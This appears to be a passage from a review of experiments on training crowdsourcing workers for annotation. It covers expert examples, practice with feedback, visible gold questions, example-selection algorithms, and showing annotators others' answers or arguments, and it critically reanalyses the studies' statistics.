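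Perhaps the solutions were not good enough to learn from. They came from ordinary workers and averaged only 420 characters, a quarter as long as the expert's. Doroudi and colleagues therefore looked at which of the 28 solutions in their pool had gone to the workers who later did best. They tested every feature they had, including the checkers' ratings and the time its author had spent, and only the solution's length predicted later accuracy (a correlation of 0.46, after dropping one badly formatted outlier). Whether the solution had reached the right answer made no obvious difference, which fits better with checkers learning how thorough to be than with their learning from correct reasoning.

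A second experiment, with 954 new workers, put this to use. One group read expert examples, another checked two solutions picked at random, and a third checked a solution of under 800 characters followed by one of at least 800. Accuracy per task was 0.59 with expert examples, 0.57 with random solutions and 0.59 with solutions chosen by length.

Filtered solutions and expert examples produced matching average results, which Doroudi and colleagues take as confirmation that filtered solutions can be as effective. But the groups were small enough by the end that the data are compatible with a true difference of six or seven points in either direction. Random solutions also came within two points, so it isn't clear that filtering helped. Everyone in the second experiment received some training, so it can't show how much better any of the three types was than no training.

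The paper's abstract goes further, describing checking as potentially "even more effective" than expert examples. This claim depends on 34 workers in the filtered group who checked a first solution of between 500 and 800 characters and a second of at least 1,000. They got 69 percent of test questions right. Doroudi and colleagues picked out this subgroup after the experiment was over, and other cutoffs might have given a less impressive number. Solutions were assigned at random, so these workers were not simply the keenest in the group, but long solutions may have driven off less keen workers before the test. If the 34 answered about as many questions each as the others did, the rest of the filtered group averaged about 56 percent, a little below the workers who checked random solutions. The 69 percent is a good reason to run another experiment in which everybody checks two long solutions,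 but it is weak evidence that checking works better than expert examples.

In *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, three of the same researchers (Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill, 2019) asked workers to write reviews comparing two similar products. Showing them one or two randomly chosen reviews by other workers did not significantly improve their writing. In a second experiment, workers who saw only high-quality reviews wrote significantly better ones afterwards, on a task similar to the one in the examples. Some of the good reviews seemed to help workers more than others, so the highest-rated work may not make the best example. Still, requesters can probably find usable examples in work they already have, as long as someone sorts the good from the bad.

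### Training people to label

Web searches and product reviews take much longer than most annotation tasks. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) tested examples on short labelling tasks, such as estimating the number of people in a photograph or rating the sentiment of a tweet on a five-point scale. They trained some workers by showing them examples of correct labels, and these workers then had to pass a test by labelling some items themselves. Other workers took a reading-comprehension test instead, and some could earn double pay for matching the majority's answer.

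According to Adam's university course summary of *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, nearly every combination of these measures gave significantly better labels than the weakest comparison groups on the first two tasks, and all three together worked best. Extra pay made the least difference. But a test that workers must pass removes those who fail, so some of the improvement credited to training must come from this selection. The reading test also raised quality, even though it didn't teach workers how to label tweets.

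Budak, Garrett and Sude (2021), in *Better Crowdcoding*, avoided that problem by letting everybody continue regardless of how they did in training. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 each to label 30 political posts as civil or uncivil, and 677 finished. The correct labels came from a team of trained students who had discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Budak and colleagues randomly assigned workers to one of four groups:

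- One group saw only a short description of each label.
- Another also read the students' 572-word codebook, with a definition of incivility, examples of each feature and a list of common errors.
- A third group practised on seven posts, and after each one learned whether they were right and read a detailed justification of the correct label.
- The last group got both the codebook and the practice.

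Accuracy was 67 percent with the short descriptions alone and 73 percent with the codebook and practice together. Most of the gain came from the practice, which alone raised the odds of a correct label by 33 percent, compared with 18 percent for the codebook alone and 37 percent for both. Budak and colleagues had written the seven justifications in advance, so nobody had to read the workers' labels to produce this feedback. In the same experiment with 217 students, the differences in overall accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance.

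Here people gained more from trying and then seeing the answer than from reading, which seems to contradict the web-search experiment, but the tasks are very different. Labelling a post takes seconds, so a mistake wastes little time, and the hard part is knowing where the requester draws the line between rude and merely forceful. An explained correction shows the worker where they drew that line wrongly. In a long search, seeing the correct answer barely helps a worker find the next one. A codebook is also not a worked example, and Budak and colleagues had no group that only read seven solved posts with their justifications. Such a group would show whether workers needed to try the posts themselves.

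Training also made workers more likely to call any post uncivil, which raised accuracy on uncivil posts but lowered it on civil ones. Five of the seven practice posts were uncivil, so workers may have come to expect incivility, but the codebook caused the same shift without any practice posts. Reading a list of ways to be uncivil probably makes people see incivility more readily. The test contained 15 posts of each kind, and the gain outweighed the loss. On a forum where nine posts in ten are civil, the same training could make the labels less accurate overall.

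Instead of training workers, a requester can buy more labels for each post and take a majority vote. Budak and colleagues simulated this with the answers they had collected. A majority vote of three workers who had practised was 77 percent accurate. Workers with only the short descriptions never reached 75 percent, even with 31 votes per post, and their accuracy began to fall beyond five votes. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most people share an idea of incivility that differs from the requester's, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. With labour valued at $15 an hour, practice without the codebook was the best option for the vast majority of the budgets they tried. Skipping instruction was better only for a requester who would pay very little for accuracy.

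Agreement between workers barely changed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 in the untrained group and 0.38 in the other three. A requester who had no answer key and had to judge the training by agreement alone would have concluded that it had almost no effect.

### Choosing the examples by algorithm

If a few practice items can improve labels, the choice of items should matter. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, treated this choice as a mathematical problem. They assume that each worker sorts images by some rule, such as "bright insects are butterflies", and keeps it while it gives the right answers. When the rule gets an image wrong, the worker switches at random to another rule, and is less likely to pick one that earlier images have strongly contradicted.

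Their algorithm, called STRICT, gives every possible rule a starting weight according to how common it is among workers. Each image that a rule gets wrong reduces the rule's weight:

new weight = old weight × 1 / (1 + e^(αc))

Here c is the confidence with which the rule gives its wrong answer, and α stands for how strongly workers react to being contradicted. STRICT then picks the image with the highest score, where the score is a sum over all the rules:

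score = sum of (old weight − new weight) × the rule's error rate

It targets rules that are both common and often wrong. Suppose half of the workers think that bright insects are butterflies, which is wrong for 30 percent of images. Another 30 percent think that large insects are butterflies, which is wrong for 20 percent, and the rest use the correct rule. Each contradiction cuts a rule's weight to a fifth. A large, drab butterfly contradicts only the colour rule and scores (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.30 = 0.12. A small, bright butterfly contradicts only the size rule and scores (0.3 − 0.06) × 0.20 = 0.048, so the drab one comes first. A second large, drab butterfly would score only (0.1 − 0.02) × 0.30 = 0.024, so the small, bright one comes next.

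STRICT continues until the expected error falls below a target. Finding the shortest such sequence is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But Singla and colleagues prove that picking the best image at each step gives a sequence not much longer than the shortest one for a somewhat stricter target. They also noticed that STRICT starts with easy images and moves on to harder ones, although difficulty is not part of its selection rule. An older method, SetCover, assumes that people abandon a rule for good after a single contradiction, and it starts with hard images.

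Singla and colleagues tested STRICT on 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers with three tasks: telling apart two invented insect species, telling butterflies from moths, and spotting an endangered woodpecker. Workers guessed the label of each teaching image and then saw the correct one. Afterwards they labelled 10 or 16 new images without feedback, which tested whether they could apply what they had learned. Workers taught by STRICT were significantly more accurate than untaught workers on all three tasks (p < 0.001 for the invented insects and the woodpecker, p = 0.01 for the butterflies and moths), and longer teaching helped more. The untaught workers had no practice either, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of seeing the right labels from that of practising.

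The evidence that carefully chosen images teach better than random ones is weaker. STRICT was better than random teaching at p = 0.05 for the invented insects and p = 0.07 for the woodpecker, and Singla and colleagues report no such test for the butterflies. These tests compare group averages at matching lengths of teaching, so each has only a handful of data points. The algorithm also needs a list of the rules that workers might be using. For the butterflies, 60 workers first labeled 160 images so that software could infer their rules, and the woodpecker task used descriptions of each bird's markings that other workers had already supplied. That preparation might be worthwhile for a project with hundreds of thousands of images. For a smaller one, a random selection of images with known labels would probably bring much of the benefit with far less work.

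## Test questions that show the correct answer

Visible gold consists of test questions that show workers the correct answer after they respond, so a requester can keep correcting them during the paid work. It suits short labelling tasks because, once someone has prepared the answers, a program can correct any number of workers within seconds.

### How the procedure works

*Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a typical version. Workers judged whether products returned by an online shop's search matched the shopper's query. An iPhone case, for example, is related to the query "iphone" but does not match it. To earn anything, workers first had to pass a test on 20 "gold" products, whose correct labels were already known. After that, every 20 products came with five gold ones. When a worker got a gold product wrong, the software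 showed the correct label and the reason for it. If a worker's accuracy on gold products fell too low, the software warned them to reread the instructions, and it blocked them if they kept making mistakes.

Good, Nanis and Su (2014), in *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, used a similar sequence for the harder task of highlighting every disease mentioned in the abstract of a medical paper. Of the 346 people who took the entry test, 145 passed and went on to annotate. They all began with the same four practice texts, and after each one they saw which diseases they had missed, which phrases they had highlighted by mistake and an overall score. They got the same feedback on one in ten of the later texts. Workers who scored very low three times in a row were blocked, but this happened to only one. Good and colleagues mention that in their earlier trials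 this feedback worked measurably better than instructions alone, but they give no figures, and everyone in the published study received it.

With hidden gold, workers never find out which items were tests, and the requester uses the scores only to remove careless workers or to give accurate ones more weight when combining answers. This can work very well even though workers learn nothing from it. In an earlier experiment that Le and colleagues cite, weighting workers by their hidden-gold scores raised the accuracy of film ratings from 95 to 99.8 percent. The requester can also reuse hidden gold more safely. But a worker who has misread the instructions will keep misreading them, and workers can't report mistakes in the answer key because they never see it.

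None of the experiments below isolated the effect of the corrections, because none compared visible gold with hidden gold under the same entry test, warnings and blocking rule.

### Visible gold on a box-drawing task

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in a photograph. The 140 photographs had between 1 and 14 faces each. The workers came from a pool of more than 8,000 people who had already qualified for box-drawing tasks, and Hettiachchi and colleagues divided the pool so that each person could take part in only one condition. Everyone read the same basic instructions, which included three correctly annotated photographs. The baseline was fairly good because the workers were experienced and had already seen examples.

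In the visible-gold conditions, a worker who submitted boxes for a gold photograph immediately saw the correct boxes next to their own. The screen also showed how many faces they had missed, how many of their boxes contained no face, and how accurate each of their remaining boxes was.

The measure of accuracy, for the feedback and for the experiment, was intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area that the two boxes cover

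Suppose a face fills a square of 10 by 10 pixels, and a worker draws a box of the right size but two pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in an area of 8 × 10 = 80 pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so the IoU is 80/120, or 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. The same two-pixel error on a face 50 pixels square would give 2,400/2,600, or 92, which is one reason scores were lower for small faces. A missed face counts as zero. If the worker boxes a second face in the same photograph with an IoU of 90 and misses a third, the mean IoU is (67 + 90 + 0)/3 = 52. Boxes drawn around things that aren't faces don't lower this average, because it covers only the real faces.

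Hettiachchi and colleagues compared visible gold with several other remedies. They had expected workers to do worse on photographs with many faces because these take more effort, so most of the other remedies either tied pay to the number of faces or split the work into smaller pieces.

| Condition | What was different | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fixed pay of 16 cents for up to 7 faces, 44 cents for 8 or more | 73.7 |
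| Variable pay | 4 cents per face, set in advance | 69.1 |
| Bonus for extra faces | 4 cents guaranteed, the rest paid after a check | 59.5 |
| Split task, faces marked from the answer key | Up to 3 faces per task | 67.5 |
| Split task, faces marked by other workers | Up to 3 faces per task | 71.7 |
| Successive workers | Each adds up to 3 boxes or corrects earlier ones | 55.6 |
| Regular visible gold | 1 photograph in 5, with a warning | 75.5 |
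| Upfront visible gold | All at the start, with a warning | 75.5 |
| Mixed visible gold | Frequent at first, then 1 in 20, with a warning | 75.7 |
| Regular visible gold with bonus | 1 in 5, with a bonus instead of a warning | 74.7 |
| Improved visible gold | Mixed schedule plus score display, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Four of the five other remedies did significantly worse than the baseline. The fifth, splitting the task with faces marked by other workers, did not differ significantly from it (p = 0.21). The bonus may have failed because workers were reluctant to label a dozen faces for a guaranteed four cents and a possible bonus. The first three kinds of visible gold in the table did significantly better than the baseline, but by less than two points.

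The improved version scored 5.6 points higher than the baseline. The paper's abstract lists this as a 7 percent improvement, which is relative to the baseline's score. The gain closed about a fifth of the gap between the baseline and perfect boxes.

Workers in the visible-gold conditions scored better without taking longer. They spent an average of 168 seconds per photograph with both regular and improved gold, compared with 183 seconds in the baseline. The expert examples in the web-search experiment, by contrast, made people work more slowly. Perhaps the corrections showed workers where the edge of a box should go, and placing it correctly takes no longer once they know.

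### How much of the gain to credit to feedback

Hettiachchi and colleagues also warned workers in the first three visible-gold conditions that they would lose access to future tasks if they scored too low on the gold, although nobody was blocked in those conditions. The baseline had no such warning, so even the two-point gain could have come partly from workers being more careful when they knew somebody was checking.

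It could also be due to chance. As in Shepherd, the significance tests count each submission separately, but the baseline's submissions came from only 24 people. Suppose workers' averages have a standard deviation of eight points. Then the average of 24 equally active workers has a standard error of 8/√24, or 1.6 points, and the difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of 2.3 points. By this rough calculation, which is not in the paper, chance differences between the workers in each group could easily produce a gain of two points, though a gain of 5.6 points would be harder to explain that way.

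The results for the split tasks add to this doubt. One group worked from face positions taken from the answer key, and the other from positions marked by other workers, who may have missed some faces. The answer key's positions were almost certainly at least as good, but the workers who used them scored four points lower. If that gap reflects differences between the two groups of people, such differences could easily explain the smaller gaps in the table too.

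The improved version's result is harder to dismiss as chance, but that version changed several things at once. A banner showed workers their current average and the pay tier it put them in. Workers with good averages earned one of two bonuses. A worker who did badly on a gold photograph immediately got another, and was blocked after failing three in a row if their overall average was also low. Hettiachchi and colleagues added these rules because a handful of workers had ignored the earlier feedback and kept submitting poor work.

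Blocking such people could raise the average a good deal by itself. If 7 percent of the photographs under the mixed schedule had come from workers who averaged 30, removing them would have lifted the score from 75.7 to 79.1 even if nobody drew better boxes. The true numbers may be quite different. Hettiachchi and colleagues favour another explanation, that a running score made workers notice how much a few careless photographs lowered it. Their explanation is supported by the fact that most of the improvement was on the photographs with the most faces, where workers are tempted to stop early. But the rules would also tend to block workers who give up on crowded photographs, so blocking could explain this pattern too.

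### Schedules, warnings and bonuses

The mixed schedule places gold at positions that follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13...). After 50 photographs, one in every 20 is gold. Its average was 0.2 points above those of the regular and upfront schedules, which is no real difference. Hettiachchi and colleagues prefer it because quality held up better over successive tasks than with upfront gold, and because it is cheaper.

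The saving grows with the length of the job. A worker who labels 100 photographs gets 20 gold ones on the regular schedule but only 11 on the mixed one. At 1,000 photographs, the numbers would be 200 and about 56. The requester pays as much for a gold answer as for a new label, so when one photograph in five is gold, they pay for 125 answers to get 100 new labels.

More frequent feedback was associated with better work in the skin-outlining competitions, but those users were learning a medical judgment. Everyone in the face experiment already knew what a face looks like. People may need only a few corrections to learn how tightly to draw a box, but many more to learn where diseased skin ends.

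Paying a bonus for good work and giving a warning for bad work produced similar results. With the regular schedule, the bonus group averaged 74.7 and the warning group 75.5, which was not a detectable difference (p = 0.26). The bonus was half of the normal payment for the photograph, while the warning cost nothing.

### The mix of correct answers

Corrections on gold questions teach workers which answers are common, as well as the intended rule. If the correct answer is "not matching" in eight of the first ten corrections, a sensible person will start to expect that answer. Le and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving five groups of workers gold sets with different mixes of correct answers. Of the 255 workers who came to the task, 149 did the entry training and 116 passed it.

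Of the products to be labelled, 82.67 percent were "not matching". In the five gold sets, that label made up 8, 23, 47, 56 and 84 percent of the correct answers. The set with 47 percent was the most balanced, with almost equal shares of "matching" and "not matching" and a few off-topic products.

Individual workers did better the more test questions they had with "not matching" as the correct answer. Their average accuracy rose steadily from 69 percent in the first group to 79 percent in the last, where the test questions had nearly the same mix of answers as the real products. But when Le and colleagues combined the workers' answers by majority vote, the balanced set gave the highest accuracy, 87.67 percent, compared with 85 percent for the set that matched the real products. Both beat the 82.67 percent that anyone could get by answering "not matching" every time. The average individual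 accuracy was below that level in every group.

The group with the most accurate individuals did not produce the most accurate votes, probably because skewed gold makes people err in the same direction. Suppose three workers are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them will be right on 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6 percent of the items. If they all miss the same items, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time. Workers who have come to expect "not matching" will tend to overlook the same rare matches, so voting can't correct those errors.

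A balanced set of test questions also makes it easier to catch people who don't read the items. Someone who always answers "not matching" would score 47 percent on the balanced set, but 84 percent on the most skewed set, where they might never get a warning.

However, the evidence for balanced gold comes from a small difference. The published percentages imply 600 test products, so the two majority votes differed by 16 products. A rough calculation that isn't in the paper, treating the two results as separate samples, gives a p-value of about 0.18. The labels also came from only a few dozen workers. The steady rise in individual accuracy across five groups is more convincing evidence that the mix affects how people answer. Budak and colleagues' mostly uncivil practice posts may have had a similar effect.

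None of this shows that visible gold improves labels, because every group in Le and colleagues' experiment received it. A group without it might have done worse than all five groups, or better than the 69 percent of workers whose gold misled them about what to expect.

### Corrections before the work or during it

Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase (2015), in *Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks*, compared trained workers with untrained ones. They gave each of 1,200 people one of four kinds of short task: finding information, detecting spam, judging sentiment or transcribing images. One group was trained before starting. A second group started at once and received training whenever they wrongly answered a question with a known answer. A third group received no training.

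Trained workers performed up to 5 percent better and finished up to 41 percent faster. These are the best results, not typical ones, but they suggest that corrections on simple tasks may improve speed more than accuracy. Training also led malicious workers to leave, so the gains again reflect both learning and the removal of bad work. According to Hettiachchi and colleagues, every question in the group that learned on the job was a gold question. This is a reasonable way to study training, but a requester who did the same would get no new labels.

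*Effective Crowd Annotation for Relation Extraction* (Liu, Soderland and colleagues, 2016) combined the two approaches in a procedure called gated instruction. Workers read sentences and marked what each one stated about a person and a place, such as that the person was born or lived there. The official guidelines for this task are strict. If a sentence states only that someone works in Paris, marking Paris as their home is an error, even if they probably live there.

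The procedure had three stages. In the tutorial, workers practised on sentences for each relation, got an explanation of every mistake and could not continue until they corrected it. They then answered five gold questions, again with feedback, and anyone who got most of them wrong had to leave. The paid work came in batches of 20 questions, with five hidden gold questions in the second, fourth and eighth batches. Workers got no corrections on these, only a summary of their results after each batch. They had to get at least eight of the latest ten gold questions right to stay.

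Liu and colleagues compared the results with labels that an earlier team had bought for the same sentences. That team had used gold questions only to throw out bad work, and took a majority vote of five workers. In a sample of 200, precision (the share of marked relations that were correct) was 0.50 in the old labels and 0.77 in the new ones. Recall (the share of true relations that workers marked) was 0.70 in the old labels and 0.78 in the new ones. Precision rose much more than recall, as one would expect if workers had learned to stop making plausible guesses.

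The better labels also improved the software trained on them. A program trained only on automatically labelled sentences scored 0.40 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Adding 10,000 sentences with the old crowd labels raised the score to 0.43, and using the new labels instead raised it to 0.47.

These gains are much larger than those in the box-drawing experiment, but the comparison behind them is weaker. The two sets of labels came from different workers at different times, with different instructions and pay, and Liu and colleagues did not assign workers at random. The results also cannot show whether the tutorial, the corrections or the screening mattered most.

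The screening was stricter than its 80 percent standard suggests. Workers had to get at least eight of ten gold questions right. According to a calculation that is not in the paper, a worker who is right 90 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of failing each check, and a worker who is right 80 percent of the time has a 32 percent chance. A worker who is right only 60 percent of the time has a 17 percent chance of passing. Ten questions are enough to give useful feedback but too few to judge a person fairly, so a requester who blocks people on this basis will lose some good workers.

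Writing correct answers for test questions costs money, and Abad, Nabi and Moschitti (2017), in *Self-Crowdsourcing Training for Relation Extraction*, tried to avoid that expense by using a program's labels instead. They had the program label 4,388 sentences for the same task and ranked them by the program's confidence score. The top tenth served as examples, and the next tenth as practice questions, on which an automated tutor corrected the workers. The 221 workers then labelled the rest. An expert checked 100 of those sentences and found that the workers' labels were 82 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for labels from gated instruction and 56 percent for the program's own labels.

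The 56 percent is the accuracy of software, not of untrained people, so the experiment doesn't show how much training improved workers' accuracy. *Autonomous Crowdsourcing through Human-Machine Collaborative Learning* (2017), a companion paper by the same three researchers, reports a significant improvement over crowdsourcing without training, on this task and on one in Arabic. With only 100 sentences, the gap between 82 and 91 percent is also uncertain. Still, on the sentences that were hard for the program, workers trained on its best guesses were evidently far more accurate than it was.

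*Let's Keep It Safe* (Mandel, Best and colleagues, 2019) found no sign that more corrections helped. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a given hint would suit a child stuck in a mathematics game. All the workers started with a short tutorial that explained why each of their answers was right or wrong. One group also got five extra practice questions with explanations, which gave them almost three times as much training. In that group, 25 percent of "yes" answers were correct, compared with 27 percent in the group with only the short tutorial. Only 11 workers supplied the answers behind these two figures, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

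In later runs, requiring workers to write a reason before answering "yes" had a much larger effect, raising the share of "yes" answers that were correct from 30 to 87 percent. This was no doubt partly because "no" became the easier answer. The samples were again small, with 15 "yes" answers in the group that gave reasons. A requester who can't tell whether mistakes come from misunderstanding or haste might try requiring reasons first, since it doesn't need an answer key.

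### What breaks the method

A mistake in visible gold teaches workers to repeat it on every similar item, whereas the same mistake in hidden gold only makes a good worker look slightly worse. Good and colleagues' task shows how this can happen even with a respected answer key. The experts sometimes highlighted "early onset" as part of a disease's name, probably depending on whether a medical database had an entry for the longer phrase. The crowd workers did not have the database, so they could not have worked out the rule. Someone who highlighted "breast cancer" where the key had "early onset breast cancer" got two errors, one for missing the disease and one for highlighting the wrong phrase.

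The usual solution is to choose gold questions with only one defensible answer. Hettiachchi and colleagues left out photographs with statues and cartoon characters, and Liu and colleagues picked unambiguous sentences that people tend to get wrong if they haven't understood the guidelines. But a requester who uses only clear cases never teaches workers how to handle unclear ones, and the workers' scores on the gold questions will overstate their accuracy on the rest. One advantage of showing workers the gold answers is that they can object to bad ones, if the requester gives them a way to do so and reads their objections.

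Workers can also recognise test questions. Showing the correction reveals that an item was a test, and browser add-ons let workers warn each other about such items in advance. Even without these warnings, workers who return to a task can remember the answers. Le and colleagues had run their task many times before, so they used test questions that had never appeared on any crowdsourcing platform. Liu and colleagues saw no collusion but thought a longer or better-paid job might attract it.

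One defence is to keep making new gold questions, for instance by having software introduce common errors into correct items, but Mandel and colleagues point out that experts must still identify those errors and write the explanations. They tried a cheaper check, a fake item that anyone paying attention would reject, such as a "hint" telling the worker how many questions remained before payment. In the first run, 61 percent of the "yes" answers from workers who passed this check were correct, but that figure was based on only nine answers. In two later runs with the same check, the figures were 30 and 24 percent. Mandel and colleagues suspected that bots had begun to do some of the work.

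Too many gold questions waste money and may discourage workers. In Le and colleagues' task, a worker who passed the entry test, labelled 20 ordinary products and then left would also have judged 25 gold products, more than half of the total. Mandel and colleagues tried making all but one of the questions in a worker's first task gold, so that task produced only one useful answer. Training takes up a much smaller share of spending when workers stay. Good and colleagues paid each worker 24 cents for the four practice texts. This came to about $35 of the $574 total, because many workers went on to annotate dozens of texts.

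Workers who answer with a language model are a newer problem. The visible-gold experiments described here date from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots that could do this sort of labelling were widely available. Workers who paste every item into a chatbot will pass any gold question the model can answer, and the corrections will go to someone who didn't choose the answers. The requester would see good scores and might conclude that the training had worked.

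Choosing clear-cut gold questions makes this worse. If a model gets 95 percent of the clear cases right but only 70 percent of the ordinary ones, the gold questions will overstate the accuracy of the model's labels by 25 percentage points. The requester could pick gold questions that current models tend to get wrong, but a worker can paste the corrections into the chatbot too. That might make the labels more accurate, which is fine if the requester only needs correct labels, but not if they want to know what people think or need human labels to check a model's answers.

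## Showing annotators someone else's answer

Visible gold works only on items whose answers the requester already knows. A reference answer (another person's or a model's answer to the same item) is much easier to get, since requesters often pay several people to label each item anyway. The annotator answers, sees the reference, and then keeps or changes their own answer. However, the reference may be wrong.

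### Why the first answer has to pay

Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, called this procedure self-correction and worked out how to pay workers for it. They wanted to catch careless slips, which workers can fix once something draws attention to them. But if only the final answer counts towards pay, workers have no reason to think about the first one. They can save time by clicking anything, waiting for the reference and copying it, which would leave the requester paying twice for the same answer.

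A correct answer therefore has to earn more if the worker gave it before seeing the reference. Take a yes-or-no question that pays 30 cents for a correct first answer, 10 cents for a correct answer that the worker switched to, and nothing for a wrong one. (This is a simplified illustration, not Shah and Zhou's own rule.) Suppose the reference disagrees with the worker, who now thinks it is right with probability q. Keeping the first answer earns 30 × (1 − q) cents on average and switching earns 10 × q, so switching pays only if

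10q > 30(1 − q), which means q > 0.75

If both kinds of correct answer paid 30 cents, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and guessing first and copying later would cost nothing.

Shah and Zhou's rule also sets a threshold above one half, but it bases pay on several hidden gold questions together. According to the peer reviews published by ICML, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, Shah and Zhou proved that no payment rule with such a threshold can make every worker answer honestly in the first stage. Many rules can do so for workers who lean towards one answer by more than a certain margin. Shah and Zhou then add a "no free lunch" condition, meant to deny payment to people who answer arbitrarily and then change their answers to match the reference. Only one rule meets this condition while keeping the margin as small as possible.

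With the threshold in the example above, a worker who is 60 percent sure that the reference is right earns more by keeping an answer that is probably wrong. One reviewer liked the threshold despite this drawback, because it makes a bad reference less likely to lead everybody to a false consensus.

The same reviewer complained, more seriously, that the paper's simulations don't use the payment rule at all. They assume that workers make fewer errors after seeing the reference, so unsurprisingly the labels improve. In these simulations, which involved no real workers, five workers with self-correction beat nine without it.

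Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) worried in *Millionaire* that references from other workers would mislead people, so they proposed hints instead. An unsure worker can open a hint in exchange for lower pay on that question. If the question is which of two photographs shows the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the hint might describe the bridge's pylons. Workers can't answer from such a hint without looking at the photographs, but someone has to write it.

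### Birds and paintings

Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018) were the first to test self-correction on real workers, in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*. They recruited 196 people through Yahoo! Crowdsourcing in Japan and paid each about a dollar for finishing, regardless of how well they did. The task was to match a photograph of a bird to one of four similar species.

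Every worker took three unaided tests of 12 birds each, with a block of 28 practice birds before the second test and another before the third. During practice, half of the workers answered, saw the answer of a high-scoring worker and could then change their own. The other half could also change their answers, but without seeing anyone else's.

In a second experiment, 191 workers matched paintings to four famous artists, with 52 paintings in each practice block. This time one group saw the correct answer after each painting and the other saw a random answer.

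| Task and what workers saw | Accuracy on the first test | Were second answers better than first ones? | Did unaided accuracy rise by the last test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, a high scorer's answer | 82.4% | Yes (F = 88.42, p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Birds, only their own answer | 83.0% | No (F = 0.23) | No (F = 1.14 across the three tests) |
| Paintings, the correct answer | 36.8% | Yes (F = 187.09, p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
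| Paintings, a random answer | 35.7% | No (F = 0.04) | No (p = 0.21) |

The workers who only reconsidered their bird answers did not improve, either on the same bird or on later ones. They had little reason to change their minds, because they were looking at the same photograph again with no criteria and no second opinion. In the Shepherd experiment, by contrast, self-assessing workers had a rubric to check their reviews against.

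The group that saw other people's answers learned a little about birds. It scored higher than the other group on the last test (F = 4.48, p < 0.05). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, based on a conversion that is not in the paper. If scores varied as much as on the first test, that is around four percentage points, or half a bird out of 12.

The design also has two weaknesses. The high scorers came from the group that saw no references, so most of that group must have worked first, and the two groups may have differed in ways that the first test didn't detect. Kobayashi and colleagues also excluded anyone who scored no better than guessing (25 percent) on either later test. That removed 12 workers from one group and 14 from the other, so it probably made little difference.

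The painting result is weaker than it looks in the table. Workers who saw correct answers improved significantly and those who saw random answers did not, but this doesn't mean the two groups differed. The direct test of whether one group improved more than the other gave F = 0.74 (p ≈ 0.48). Kobayashi and colleagues call the effect "quite trivial".

All three tests came within a single sequence of tasks, and the last immediately followed the second practice block, so the effects their title calls "long-term" would be better described as "later in the same job". In 2021 the same team found that the benefit did not carry over to similar tasks.

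### Adding reasons to the answer

Workers who see only a reference answer can tell that somebody disagrees but not why. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) had workers give an answer, write a justification, read an argument for the opposite answer and then decide whether to change theirs. The task was to decide whether a sentence states that a person lived in a place. Liu and colleagues had used the same task for gated instruction, and most of the sentences in *MicroTalk* were among the hardest in that earlier collection.

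Workers who went through all the steps were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who only answered (p = 0.0003). Requiring a written justification alone was associated with 66 percent accuracy, which leaves five points of the gain for seeing an opposing argument. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra writing had also driven away some weaker workers, although dropout did not differ significantly.

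They then built a system in which the first worker to give each answer had to justify it, and later workers saw an argument only if it opposed their own answer. The system kept only people who wrote fairly complex justifications, and it reached 84 percent accuracy on 20 sentences. For the same money, a majority vote of workers who gave only an answer reached 58 percent, and a more sophisticated way of combining their answers reached 64 percent. Extra votes did not help because the majority was wrong about many of these sentences, as in Budak and colleagues' simulations with political posts. On an ordinary batch of sentences, where the majority is usually right, the advantage would be much smaller.

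*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed. On the same kind of sentences, chatting raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and a single written argument raised it by 6.8 (p = 0.01). Based on the published averages, chatting took workers over 20 times as long per question as reading an argument and reconsidering, for about two and a half times the gain.

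Chats can also handle questions with many possible answers, where nobody could write a rebuttal to every alternative in advance. In a word-association game with seven to ten options per question, the accuracy of 12 workers rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. The experiment had no comparison group, and workers kept meeting new partners as long as they disagreed with someone, so one person with the right answer could eventually convince everyone.

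Neither result shows that workers would label more accurately afterwards without help. Chen and colleagues tested this with four new sentences that workers labelled alone. Those who had chatted got 73.9 percent right, those who had read arguments 69.3 percent, and those who had done neither 66.7 percent. The differences were not significant, but with so few sentences and workers, the test could easily have missed a gain of several points.

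A larger experiment suggests that a substantial learning effect is unlikely, at least over a few items. Ho and Yin (2018), in *Working in Pairs*, had Mechanical Turk workers tell huskies from malamutes (388 people), read number plates (382) or transcribe speech (250). Everybody did four tasks alone and two with a partner, whose answer they saw and could discuss for two minutes. Ho and Yin randomised whether the shared tasks came first or last and didn't tell workers the order, which kept them from choosing the version they preferred.

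Discussion improved the answers on all three tasks. On the dog task, the error rate of a majority vote fell from around 20 percent to 10. But workers who had just finished two discussions did no better on the next two items, which they did alone, than workers who had had none.

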